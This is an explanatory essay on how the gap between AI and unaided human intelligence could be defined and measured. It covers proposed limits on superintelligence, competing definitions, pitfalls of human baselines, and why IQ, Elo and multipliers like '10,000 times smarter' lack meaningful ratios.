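# How far AI could exceed unaided human intelligence, and how the gap is measured

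## What it means for a machine to exceed human intelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that is far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system roughly at the human level on most of those tasks. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued over whether machines will pass the human level and how far beyond it they could go. The second question has recently become a practical one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by the AI company OpenAI on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

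Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree to "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and to pass each new threshold of capability only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. In a statement the same day, which appears in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and human capabilities increase. The two executives are concerned even about well-behaved machines. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

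OpenAI's proposed principles give no number for how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They also name nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a company that breaks the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggest perplexity as the measure, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had recommended it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would bind a company even without a figure. But it is hard to see how anyone could tell from the principles alone that a model had gone too far.

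### What a limit would have to specify

If AI companies agreed to build nothing more than twice as capable as people, they would first have to choose which people to use as the baseline. Most adults cannot prove a theorem in number theory, so a model that proves one exceeds any multiple of the typical adult's ability at that task, but professional mathematicians might find the same proof routine.

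A claim that a machine is twice as intelligent as people also needs a scale on which "twice" has a meaning. If people answer 45% of a test's questions correctly and a model answers 90% correctly, the model is twice as good measured by correct answers. Measured by mistakes, the same results make it five and a half times as good, because people get 55% wrong and the model gets 10% wrong.

Combining scores from different domains requires someone to choose how much weight each domain gets, because the test results do not determine the weights. Suppose a model scores three times the human figure in mathematics and half the human figure in spatial reasoning. If the two count equally, the average is 1.75, which the agreement allows. If mathematics carries three quarters of the weight, the average is about 2.4, and the company has broken the agreement.

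Altman and Brockman avoid some of these problems, at least at first, by proposing that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test requires no general comparison of minds, only a judgment about whether developers can keep track of a particular model. But it limits only the loss of oversight, so a very capable model that was easy to monitor would pass. Their promise to raise the limits as human capabilities grow also reintroduces the problem of defining a human baseline. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, every new model raises the baseline for the next.

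OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly rate at which AI capability grows. Such a cap needs no human baseline because it compares models only with earlier models. It would still need a scale for measuring capability and a way to combine progress in different fields.

### Capability and its neighbours

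A capability is what a system can reliably do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, which include the time allowed, the tools, the number of tries and the amount of computation. For example, a model that solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts does not have the capability to solve it on demand, but it comes close when it is allowed fifty attempts and combined with a program that recognises a correct answer.

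Intelligence usually means a general ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues first posted in June 2026, excludes AlphaGo from superintelligence for this reason.

Speed is distinct from capability. A language model can read several books in seconds, which no person can do, but may still answer questions about them incorrectly. Running it twice as fast would produce the same wrong answers in half the time. Speed does increase capability when there is a deadline, or when the system can use the time it saves to check its work and try other approaches.

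Knowledge also does not guarantee capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, found in February that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

Power over the world is the ability to bring things about, and it depends on money, legal authority, access to machinery and other people's cooperation. A head of state can have a bridge built without being able to calculate the load on a beam, while the engineer who can calculate it may have no say in whether the bridge is built. Much of the concern about superintelligence is about the power that capability might bring. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to go well past the human level, but they insist that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory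 of computation would constrain it like anything else.

### Three definitions of a mind beyond the human level

The British mathematician Irving John Good published the earliest influential definition in 1965. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, his paper began the line of thought later called the technological singularity. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a demanding comparison with individuals, since the machine has to beat the best physicist at physics and the best poet at poetry. Because it must win in every field, Good did not need to weigh one field against another, but he did not specify how large its lead must be.

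Good inferred that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed everyone at designing AI could set off the same process even if it was hopeless at poetry and so fell short of Good's definition.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, popularized the word "superintelligence" with a 2014 book of that title. He defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a machine could fall short in a few fields and still qualify. The definition leaves fairly open which humans the machine must exceed. Bostrom also described three possible forms. The first does everything a human mind can do, but much faster, so enough speed alone can qualify. The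 second consists of many lesser minds working together. The third is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher threshold. They define AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. One reason for choosing groups is that software can be copied perfectly, so a single ASI might consist of millions of instances that work in parallel and share what they learn. It is not obvious whether to call that an individual or an organisation, but the distinction is unimportant if the threshold is above the largest organisations.

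For Genewein and colleagues, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 working years, or about five thousand full careers. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass only one person at a time. A system that did so in every subject could still be outperformed by an entire research field given a decade, so it could meet Good's definition without meeting that of Genewein and colleagues.

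The one restriction on the hypothetical experts is that they can use only the technology and culture of 2010. Without a rule like this, the definition would not work, because a sufficiently capable group of people could first build a superintelligence and then use it to solve the problem. But the rule also makes the comparison impossible to run, because nobody can gather twenty thousand experts and take away everything they have learned since 2010. Any claim that a system has reached this level will therefore rest on judgement and extrapolation.

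Genewein and colleagues considered another test, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it barely changes its performance. The test has some appeal because researchers could approximate it by comparing an AI alone with the same AI plus a team. The DeepMind group set it aside, partly because people may still improve an AI's results when it is far above human level, and partly because readers might wrongly conclude that people would have no role once a system passed. The group also acknowledged that a system that matches human experts in every field but exceeds them in none would fall between their two definitions, though it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too.

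OpenAI's 2023 essay described it as conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. The first claim compares AI with individuals and the second compares it with organisations. A company's output depends on its capital and customers as well as on intelligence, so the second claim is partly about power.

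### How current models are made and run

The systems at issue today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. Developers set the weights by training the network in stages, not by writing rules for chemistry or grammar into it.

In pretraining, a language model processes an enormous quantity of text, cut into short pieces. At each point it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that piece more probable. Learning some chemistry, for example, makes it much easier to predict the last line of a worked chemistry solution. Bengio and colleagues describe training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised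 chips. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later techniques mainly harness it.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation reaches the right result. Automatic checks are especially relevant to exceeding human intelligence because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, regardless of whether any person would have reached it that way.

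A trained model can also use more or less compute to answer a question. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Many models use more of it by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, breaking the problem into parts and sometimes going back over mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025, improvement has come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra compute at the time of use. A model therefore has no single level of capability to measure. The same model can fail a problem with little compute and solve it with more, and its capability also depends on whether developers add software that lets it search the web, run programs or carry out a plan over many steps.

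Researchers measure AI ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, serves as one. It has six problems worth seven points each and a large group of human contestants to compare with. In 2025 AI systems reached its gold-medal standard, but the score measures performance on those six problems only. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than the test.

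### The best systems in December 2026

AI has advanced quickly even within the year. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The later revision of the DeepMind report lists much larger tasks. AI has since converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. In mathematics it has done what no person had managed, most famously by proving the Riemann hypothesis in November.

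Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as AGI, since the definition requires median human performance on most cognitive tasks and the models' abilities are uneven. In February, the weak points included reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. If the weakest abilities are the last to reach human level, the first AGI will already be far better than people at many other tasks, as Genewein and colleagues expect.

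## Which humans, with which tools

AI companies rarely specify which people a machine has to match to count as human-level. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind's requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "humans" in either definition could mean the best human at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over all of humanity. Some writers seem to mean a large group of people, or all of humanity together. A model can easily exceed some of these baselines but not others.

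### The same task with different people

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model reads the files of 100 patients with rare diseases and diagnoses 70 correctly. The median adult has no medical training and would get almost none right, so the model far exceeds that baseline, but so does any decent medical student. Specialists are a more serious comparison. If they get 60 right on average, the model beats the typical specialist too.

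The best specialist in the world is hard to identify. If a thousand equally skilled specialists took the test, each with a 60% chance on every file, luck alone would give the top scorer about 75. That person would seem to beat the model, but would probably score about 60 on a fresh set of files. The best doctor for blood disorders is also seldom the best for nerve disorders, so a "best human" across many fields is a composite of several people.

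How much better five specialists do than one depends on how they combine their answers. Suppose again that each has a 60% chance of being right on every file, and that their mistakes are independent. If the team accepts a diagnosis only when at least three members reach it, the team gets about 68 files right, slightly fewer than the model. If the members can recognise the right diagnosis as soon as one of them proposes it, they get about 99. Both figures are optimistic, because real specialists learned from similar textbooks and tend to miss the same cases. A whole hospital could also order another blood test, but it would then be doing a different task, and part of its advantage would come from money and equipment.

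The time allowed can also reverse the ranking. A specialist might get 45 files right with ten minutes for each, which is fewer than the model, but 85 with a week for each, which is more. Genewein and colleagues address this in their definition of superintelligence by giving the human experts ten years, but their definition of AGI sets no time limit for the median person.

### What "unaided" takes away

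An unaided human is a person who works without AI, software, reference works or colleagues. They can still use what they have learned, most of which came from other people.

Taking away learning as well would leave very little. A person who had never been taught would have no written numbers, and perhaps no words for large ones, so they could not start a school algebra problem however good their brain was. Much of the difference between this person and a professional mathematician is accumulated culture. AI models learn from human writing, so comparing them with people denied that writing would be lopsided, though a biologist might still want that comparison.

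A mathematician without paper still has their training but has to hold every intermediate result in memory. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes sixteen single-digit multiplications and then some addition, which is easy on paper and hard for most people without it. The definition of "unaided" does not mention paper, but allowing it seems fair because models can write out their working too.

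A mathematician with a library doesn't need to have learned a theorem, only to know roughly where to look for it. Closed-book exams forbid looking things up, and a model without internet access is formally under the same rule, since it too works from what it has learned. But current models can memorise large parts of the internet, as Genewein and colleagues note, so the model still has much of the library's content available during the exam. On a test of recall, much of the model's lead will therefore reflect how much it was able to read.

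A mathematician with a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas exactly, can expand an expression with thousands of terms in seconds. An unaided colleague would be far slower, though the two may be equally good at deciding which expression is worth expanding. Fletcher and Khan observe that search engines and spreadsheets have long outdone any individual at recall and calculation without anyone calling them AGI. If a model is allowed to run such programs during a test and the people are not, part of its lead comes from the programs.

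### Whether tools are part of the mind

Some philosophers doubt that there is a principled line between a person and their tools. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often rotate shapes on the screen to work out whether they fit.

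Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that its work should count too. In their view, any process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it.

Clark and Chalmers extended the argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto looks up the address of a museum and walks there, while a woman called Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto had a belief about the address before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

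The main objection to counting tools as part of the mind is that a mind consists of the resources a person can bring to any task anywhere, whereas a calculator can be taken away. Clark and Chalmers replied that a resource counts if it is reliably there when the person needs it. The brain is not perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk, and an engineer who always carries a slide rule can count on having it. Other critics object that marks in a notebook mean something only because people interpret them, while brain states have a meaning of their own. That objection could decide whether a notebook holds beliefs, but it has little bearing on how well the notebook's owner does on a test.

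Clark and Chalmers granted that the brain and body form a portable package that is interesting in its own right, which is enough to justify an unaided baseline. A researcher can accept that Otto's notebook is part of his mind and still want to know what he can do without it.

It is less clear whether an AI assistant could be part of its user's mind in the same way. Otto almost always consults his notebook, can reach it easily, and trusts what he reads there automatically. He also wrote down each entry because he had accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition is necessary. They thought the internet would usually fail several of the conditions. An AI assistant's answers are often new to the user, and a careful user does not trust them automatically. By these conditions, the assistant comes closer to being part of the mind of a user who believes everything it produces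 than of one who checks its answers.

### People who use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for comparing AI with people who have tools. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they denied that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. They think human intelligence is special because we can use tools and absorb other intelligences into our own. They also think the important question is about power, and that people have always gained power through technology.

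They concede that chess is an exception, because a person playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates three limits on human ability: computation, as in chess; limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing; and missing knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks are not like chess, so faster or deeper calculation would not put AI far ahead of people.

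This baseline matters for estimating the danger that an AI system could overpower human institutions, because those institutions will have computers and probably other AI systems. Comparing the system with people working from memory would leave out most of the institutions' defences.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, objects that the earlier paper's claim is roughly true by construction. A baseline of people plus AI rises with every new model, as Altman and Brockman's limits might. Suppose unaided people score 40 on some test every year, while successive models score 50, 70 and 90. The models' lead over unaided people grows from 10 points to 50. But people who use each new model, and defer to it whenever it is right, score at least 50, 70 and 90, so the models never lead them. A comparison with aided people alone would therefore not show that the models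 had improved.

A person using a model can score lower than the model would alone, because people sometimes overrule it when it is right. In chess, human help seems to have stopped being useful. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer and argued that they beat the strongest computer alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner became useless in about 2013. Comparing a model with a person using that model therefore measures what the person still contributes, not how far the model is above people.

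The same reply cites protein structure prediction as evidence that chess is not a special case. It gives a figure of about 40% for the accuracy at which humans plateaued and about 90% for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. But the research groups behind the earlier scores were already using prediction software, so the "human" figure is an aided one. An unaided biochemist would have done far worse.

An unaided baseline is much more stable over time, though it shifts slightly as schooling changes and people retain what they learn from AI. A chess player who has trained against computer programs for years plays differently because of them, even when playing unaided. An aided baseline can also be stable if someone fixes the date of the tools, as Genewein and colleagues do by allowing their experts only the technology of 2010. A baseline with a fixed date is clearly better for measuring how large the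 gap has become. People with current AI are the right comparison for judging whether the system could do without them or defeat them.

### How human baselines go wrong

To produce a human baseline, researchers give people the same tasks as the AI and score the answers in the same way. In practice the two tests often differ, and small differences can change the result. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured the effect of such differences in visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers a question about an image. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and cut each to two possible answers, so that guessing would get half of them right. They then tested 20 models, 100 people online and another 20 people in a laboratory, varying how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first.

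| How long people saw the image | When they first saw the question | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. Only six scored higher than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Whether the other seven count as above or below human therefore depends on how the people were tested. People can't move their eyes in 80 milliseconds, and few benchmark makers would choose so short a time, so the drop from thirteen to six probably exaggerates the usual uncertainty in such comparisons. But even with unlimited time, people scored about five points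 higher when they read the question first.

Even the most generous of these conditions was unfair to people, because they saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, participants got only 61% right in their best condition, while the benchmark's makers had published a human score of about 99%. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 models that read image and question together answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did in any condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been impossible to see on the screen. If so, the display may explain part of the lead that some of the six winning models had.

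The number of answer options also matters. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on 192 of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. The models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26, so the comparison changed little. But comparing a two-option human score with a model's score on the full question would give people a large, undeserved advantage.

Sampling is a problem even when the conditions match. Kang and colleagues recruited their online participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Such participants are convenient, but they are not a random sample of humanity, and they would be close to useless for a test of medicine or law.

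Pay affects how hard people try. Participants on a flat fee earn more per hour by answering quickly, whereas a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to slow down. Researchers can catch the most careless participants by adding questions that anyone paying attention will get right. In the online study, 84 of the 100 participants passed all eight of these checks, and in a follow-up the researchers excluded one person for clicking through.

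Experts are expensive, so expert baselines are often small. If individual experts' scores typically differ from the group's average by 10 points, the average of four experts will typically be off by about 5. Adding more questions does not remove this error, because the four may be better or worse than other experts. Results on single questions are even less reliable. Kang and colleagues had about six online answers for each question in each condition. If five of six people get a question right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to nearly 100%. The study's overall averages are much more reliable because they draw on thousands of answers.

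Readers usually cannot tell which of these problems affect a published baseline. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part, and only one paper stated a time limit. The studies may have been careful, but the papers don't report enough detail to tell.

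AI developers' own reports have had similar gaps. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, a developer that uses a human baseline should state the number of people, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they had. A developer without a baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few appeared in none of the reports.

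### What a claim of "superhuman" must state

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, defines superhuman AI on his website as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* calls this "pretty vague", and it does leave out nearly everything that a reader would need in order to test the claim. For any particular result, a developer should state:

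- the tasks, the answer format and the scoring rule, and whether they were the same for people and for the AI;
- how many people took part, what training they had and how the researchers recruited them;
- whether the AI beat the median participant, the average expert, the top scorer or a team, and how the team combined its answers;
- how much time and how many attempts each side had, and how much compute the AI used;
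- what each side could use, including paper, reference works, software, the internet and other people;
- the date of the human results and, if people had AI, which model they used;
- how the researchers paid participants, and whose answers they excluded;
- the size of the lead, with a margin of error that reflects the number of people as well as the number of questions;
- any remaining difference between the two tests, such as an image that the AI received in full detail and people saw on a small screen.

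## Whether intelligence comes in units

Calling a model twice as intelligent as a group of people is meaningful only if their scores are on the right kind of scale. A developer can't justify the claim just by describing the people, the tools and the time limit exactly.

### What different scales allow

The usual classification of scales comes from S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who hoped it would settle a dispute over whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated the question for seven years, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens (1946) proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement comes in several forms, and that the useful question about any set of numbers is which form it has.

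An ordinal scale gives only an order. Mineralogists rank minerals by which scratches which, so a mineral rated 8 is harder than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as hard. An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another. Stevens's fourth type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts.

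Stevens told the types of measurement scale apart by asking which changes to the numbers leave them as useful as before. For example, three AI systems, A, B and C, might score 10, 20 and 40 on a test.

| Change to the scores | A | B | C | What is still true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 40 | B has twice A's score and C has twice B's |
| Multiply by 3 | 30 | 60 | 120 | B has twice A's score and C has twice B's |
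| Add 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | C's lead over B is twice B's lead over A |
| Count the doublings above 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C is ahead of B, and B is ahead of A |
| Move B close to C | 10 | 35 | 40 | C is ahead of B, and B is ahead of A |

A ratio scale allows only one change in the table, the multiplication. An interval scale also allows the addition, and an ordinal scale allows every change.

A test's designers can easily change the ratios between systems' scores by changing the questions. Suppose systems A, B and C score 10, 20 and 40. If the designers add 100 easy questions that all three answer correctly, the scores become 110, 120 and 140, and B is no longer "twice as good" as A, although neither system has changed. If they instead replace 15 questions that only C could answer with 15 that both B and C can answer, the scores become 10, 35 and 40.

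The count of correct answers is on a ratio scale, so it is accurate to say that B gave twice as many as A. But it is a mistake to treat the count as a measure of ability, because a system that gets nothing right on a hard test may still be able to do a great deal.

Statisticians have long objected to another part of Stevens's scheme, his rule that the type of scale decides which statistics a researcher may use. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software were following the scheme without answering the classical criticisms of it. Stevens himself thought averages of ordinal data strictly improper but admitted that they often led to fruitful results. Even a researcher who ignores the rule needs some reason to think that a score of zero means no ability before calling one system twice as able as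 another.

### IQ

Test makers produce an IQ scale by giving the same questions to a large sample of people and ranking them by their results. They convert each rank into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15 points. About one person in 44 reaches 130, one in 740 reaches 145 and one in 32,000 reaches 160.

IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 by convention, and the ratio between two scores depends on that choice. An IQ of 150 is twice an IQ of 75, but on a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 833 and 333, a ratio of two and a half.

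An IQ of 195 corresponds to about one person in eight billion, roughly the world's population, and an IQ of 200 to one in 76 billion. Scores above about 195 therefore cannot describe anyone's rank among living people and only extend the formula for the curve.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. That is about 424 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, the odds of a person scoring that high are one in a number with about 39,000 digits. Bostrom argued that we would still have no idea what the AI could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it could be a set of special-purpose programs that excel at IQ questions and little else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Susan Schneider calls such lopsided systems "savant" AI.

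Psychologists also disagree about whether IQ is an interval scale. Stevens wrote that researchers usefully assess intelligence on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable, since the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because test makers chose a bell curve. The psychologist Joel Michell goes further and argues that his field has largely assumed, without testing it, that traits such as intelligence are quantities at all.

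According to *Representational Measurement Theory*, earlier critics were right that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but wrong to conclude that the mind cannot be measured scientifically. One step up in ability would be a real unit if it multiplied a person's odds of answering correctly by the same amount on every question, easy or hard. Establishing this would not require combining two minds, as lengths are combined by laying rods end to end.

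Real test questions are rarely so regular, because some separate strong candidates from weak ones much more sharply than others. Even a perfectly regular test would only give equal steps in the odds of answering its questions correctly, which need not be equal steps in intelligence. Treating IQ as an interval scale is probably harmless when comparing 100 with 115, but it doesn't help interpret an IQ of 6,455. Neither side of the dispute offers a zero point, and Stevens thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence.

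### Elo ratings

Chess players have a scale that does not depend on ranks in a population. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The prediction is the same for ratings of 1,200 and 800 as for 2,800 and 2,400, so as far as the formula fits real games, equal differences have equal meaning.

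The zero on the Elo scale is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. Ratios of ratings are therefore meaningless. A player rated 1,400 should outscore one rated 700 by about 56 to 1, but a player rated 2,800 should outscore one rated 1,400 by more than 3,000 to 1, even though the higher rating is double the lower in both cases. The capability indices that researchers calculate for AI models from many benchmarks have similarly arbitrary units.

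Elo ratings contain a ratio scale, but it measures the odds of winning. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds against any opponent by ten, and gaining about 120 doubles them. Ten times the odds doesn't mean ten times the ability, because a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in odds. A runner who is reliably 1% faster than a rival might win 999 races out of 1,000.

Chess programs make it harder to measure intelligence by the odds of winning. The best programs almost never lose to people, partly because they never make the clear mistakes that lose games, so their odds have no obvious upper limit. Yet few players would conclude that the programs are infinitely better at chess. Most work is also not a contest, so an engineer whose bridge carries its load doesn't lose to someone who could have designed a slightly better one.

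### Ten thousand times smarter

The best-known multiplier for superintelligence comes from Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reports that Son told an audience in Barcelona in 2017 that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's. The average is 100, so that makes 100,000. But if test makers had set the average at zero, as statisticians often do with standard scores, 1,000 times the average would also be zero, the same score as an average person's.

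By October 2023 Son had changed both the baseline and the multiplier. CNN (2023) reported that he expected AGI to be ten times more intelligent than the sum of all human intelligence, and artificial superintelligence to surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a school newsletter from Tokyo, quotes the same speech, in which Son based the larger number on neuron counts. He said that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person, so AI would be to us as we are to goldfish.

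Son had therefore multiplied a number of neurons. Neuron counts form a ratio scale, but they are a poor measure of intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Earlier in the same speech, Son had also said that intelligence depends on hardware and learning, and the goldfish figure covers only hardware. The figure also compares one fish with one person, whereas the newsletter gives the total intelligence of humanity as the baseline for the 10,000.

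At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2024, Son changed the baseline from all of humanity to one person. In the transcript, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), he explains that he means a system 10,000 times smarter than any genius, not the work of 10,000 people. If intelligence can be added up at all, this change lowers the baseline by a factor of about eight billion, yet he kept the multiplier at 10,000.

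Son told the shareholders that he had chosen the figure of 10,000 himself and that 100 would also do, because people would be equally unable to compete with either. The number is therefore a vivid way of making an ordinal claim, that AI would be far ahead of people. According to a list of submitted questions that SoftBank Group published, one shareholder asked for the logic behind the 10,000 and pointed out that computers already exceed it in calculating speed. Son did not answer the question at the meeting.

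He repeated the number in December 2025, telling South Korea's president that AI would be "10,000 times smarter than us" and using the goldfish comparison again, according to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* reports the same definition from the June 2026 shareholder meeting.

### The human range as a unit

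A more careful approach bases the unit on differences between people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates how quickly AI might improve once it automates AI research. The forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that matches the best person in the field, works faster, and is cheap enough for its developer to run many copies. The unit is the gap between this system and an automated version of the median researcher at an AGI company. A superintelligent AI researcher is two of these gaps above the superhuman one.

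This is an improvement on Son's number, because people who have worked with both typical and outstanding researchers have some idea of the gap. But "twice the gap" requires an interval scale, and the definition does not supply one, so its wording allows two readings. If the best researcher makes progress four times as fast as the median one, the gap could be the difference between them, which is three times the median researcher's speed. Adding two more such gaps gives a system ten times as fast as the median. The gap could also be the ratio, a factor of four, and applying it twice more gives a system 64 times as fast as the median.

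The size of a unit defined as the gap between the average person and the best also depends on how many people are compared. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Comparing 10,000 people instead of 100 therefore makes the unit about 50% larger, even though the distribution of ability is the same.

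The assumption hardest to justify is that the scale continues past the best person. Height has such a scale because centimetres exist independently of people. If the median man is 175 centimetres tall and the tallest is 250, someone two gaps above the tallest would be 400 centimetres tall. No such measure exists for research ability. If the best researchers are better mainly because they choose more promising experiments, a machine that always made the best choice might be less than one gap above them. Or it might have ways of doing research that no person has, in which case a scale based on differences between people would be a poor guide to its results. Nobody has observed a researcher two gaps above the best, so the definition can't be checked against real results.

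People can often rank gaps in ability without having a unit for them. Most mathematicians would agree that the gap between a first-year student and a professor is larger than the gap between two professors. In the same sense, a forecaster can meaningfully claim that AI will exceed the best researchers by more than those researchers exceed typical ones. Claiming that the first gap will be twice as large as the second would require a unit.

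### Quantities that do have ratios

Time, cost, compute and error rates all have a true zero, so it makes sense to call one value ten times another. None of these quantities is intelligence itself, and each leaves out a different aspect of it.

A model that finishes an hour's work in six minutes is ten times as fast as the person who needs the hour. This ratio doesn't measure the quality of the result, and it is undefined if either of them cannot finish the task. It can also be very large between two people. A specialist might answer in one minute a question that would take a bright newcomer a month of study, or about 10,000 minutes of work. Few people would say this makes the specialist 10,000 times as smart.

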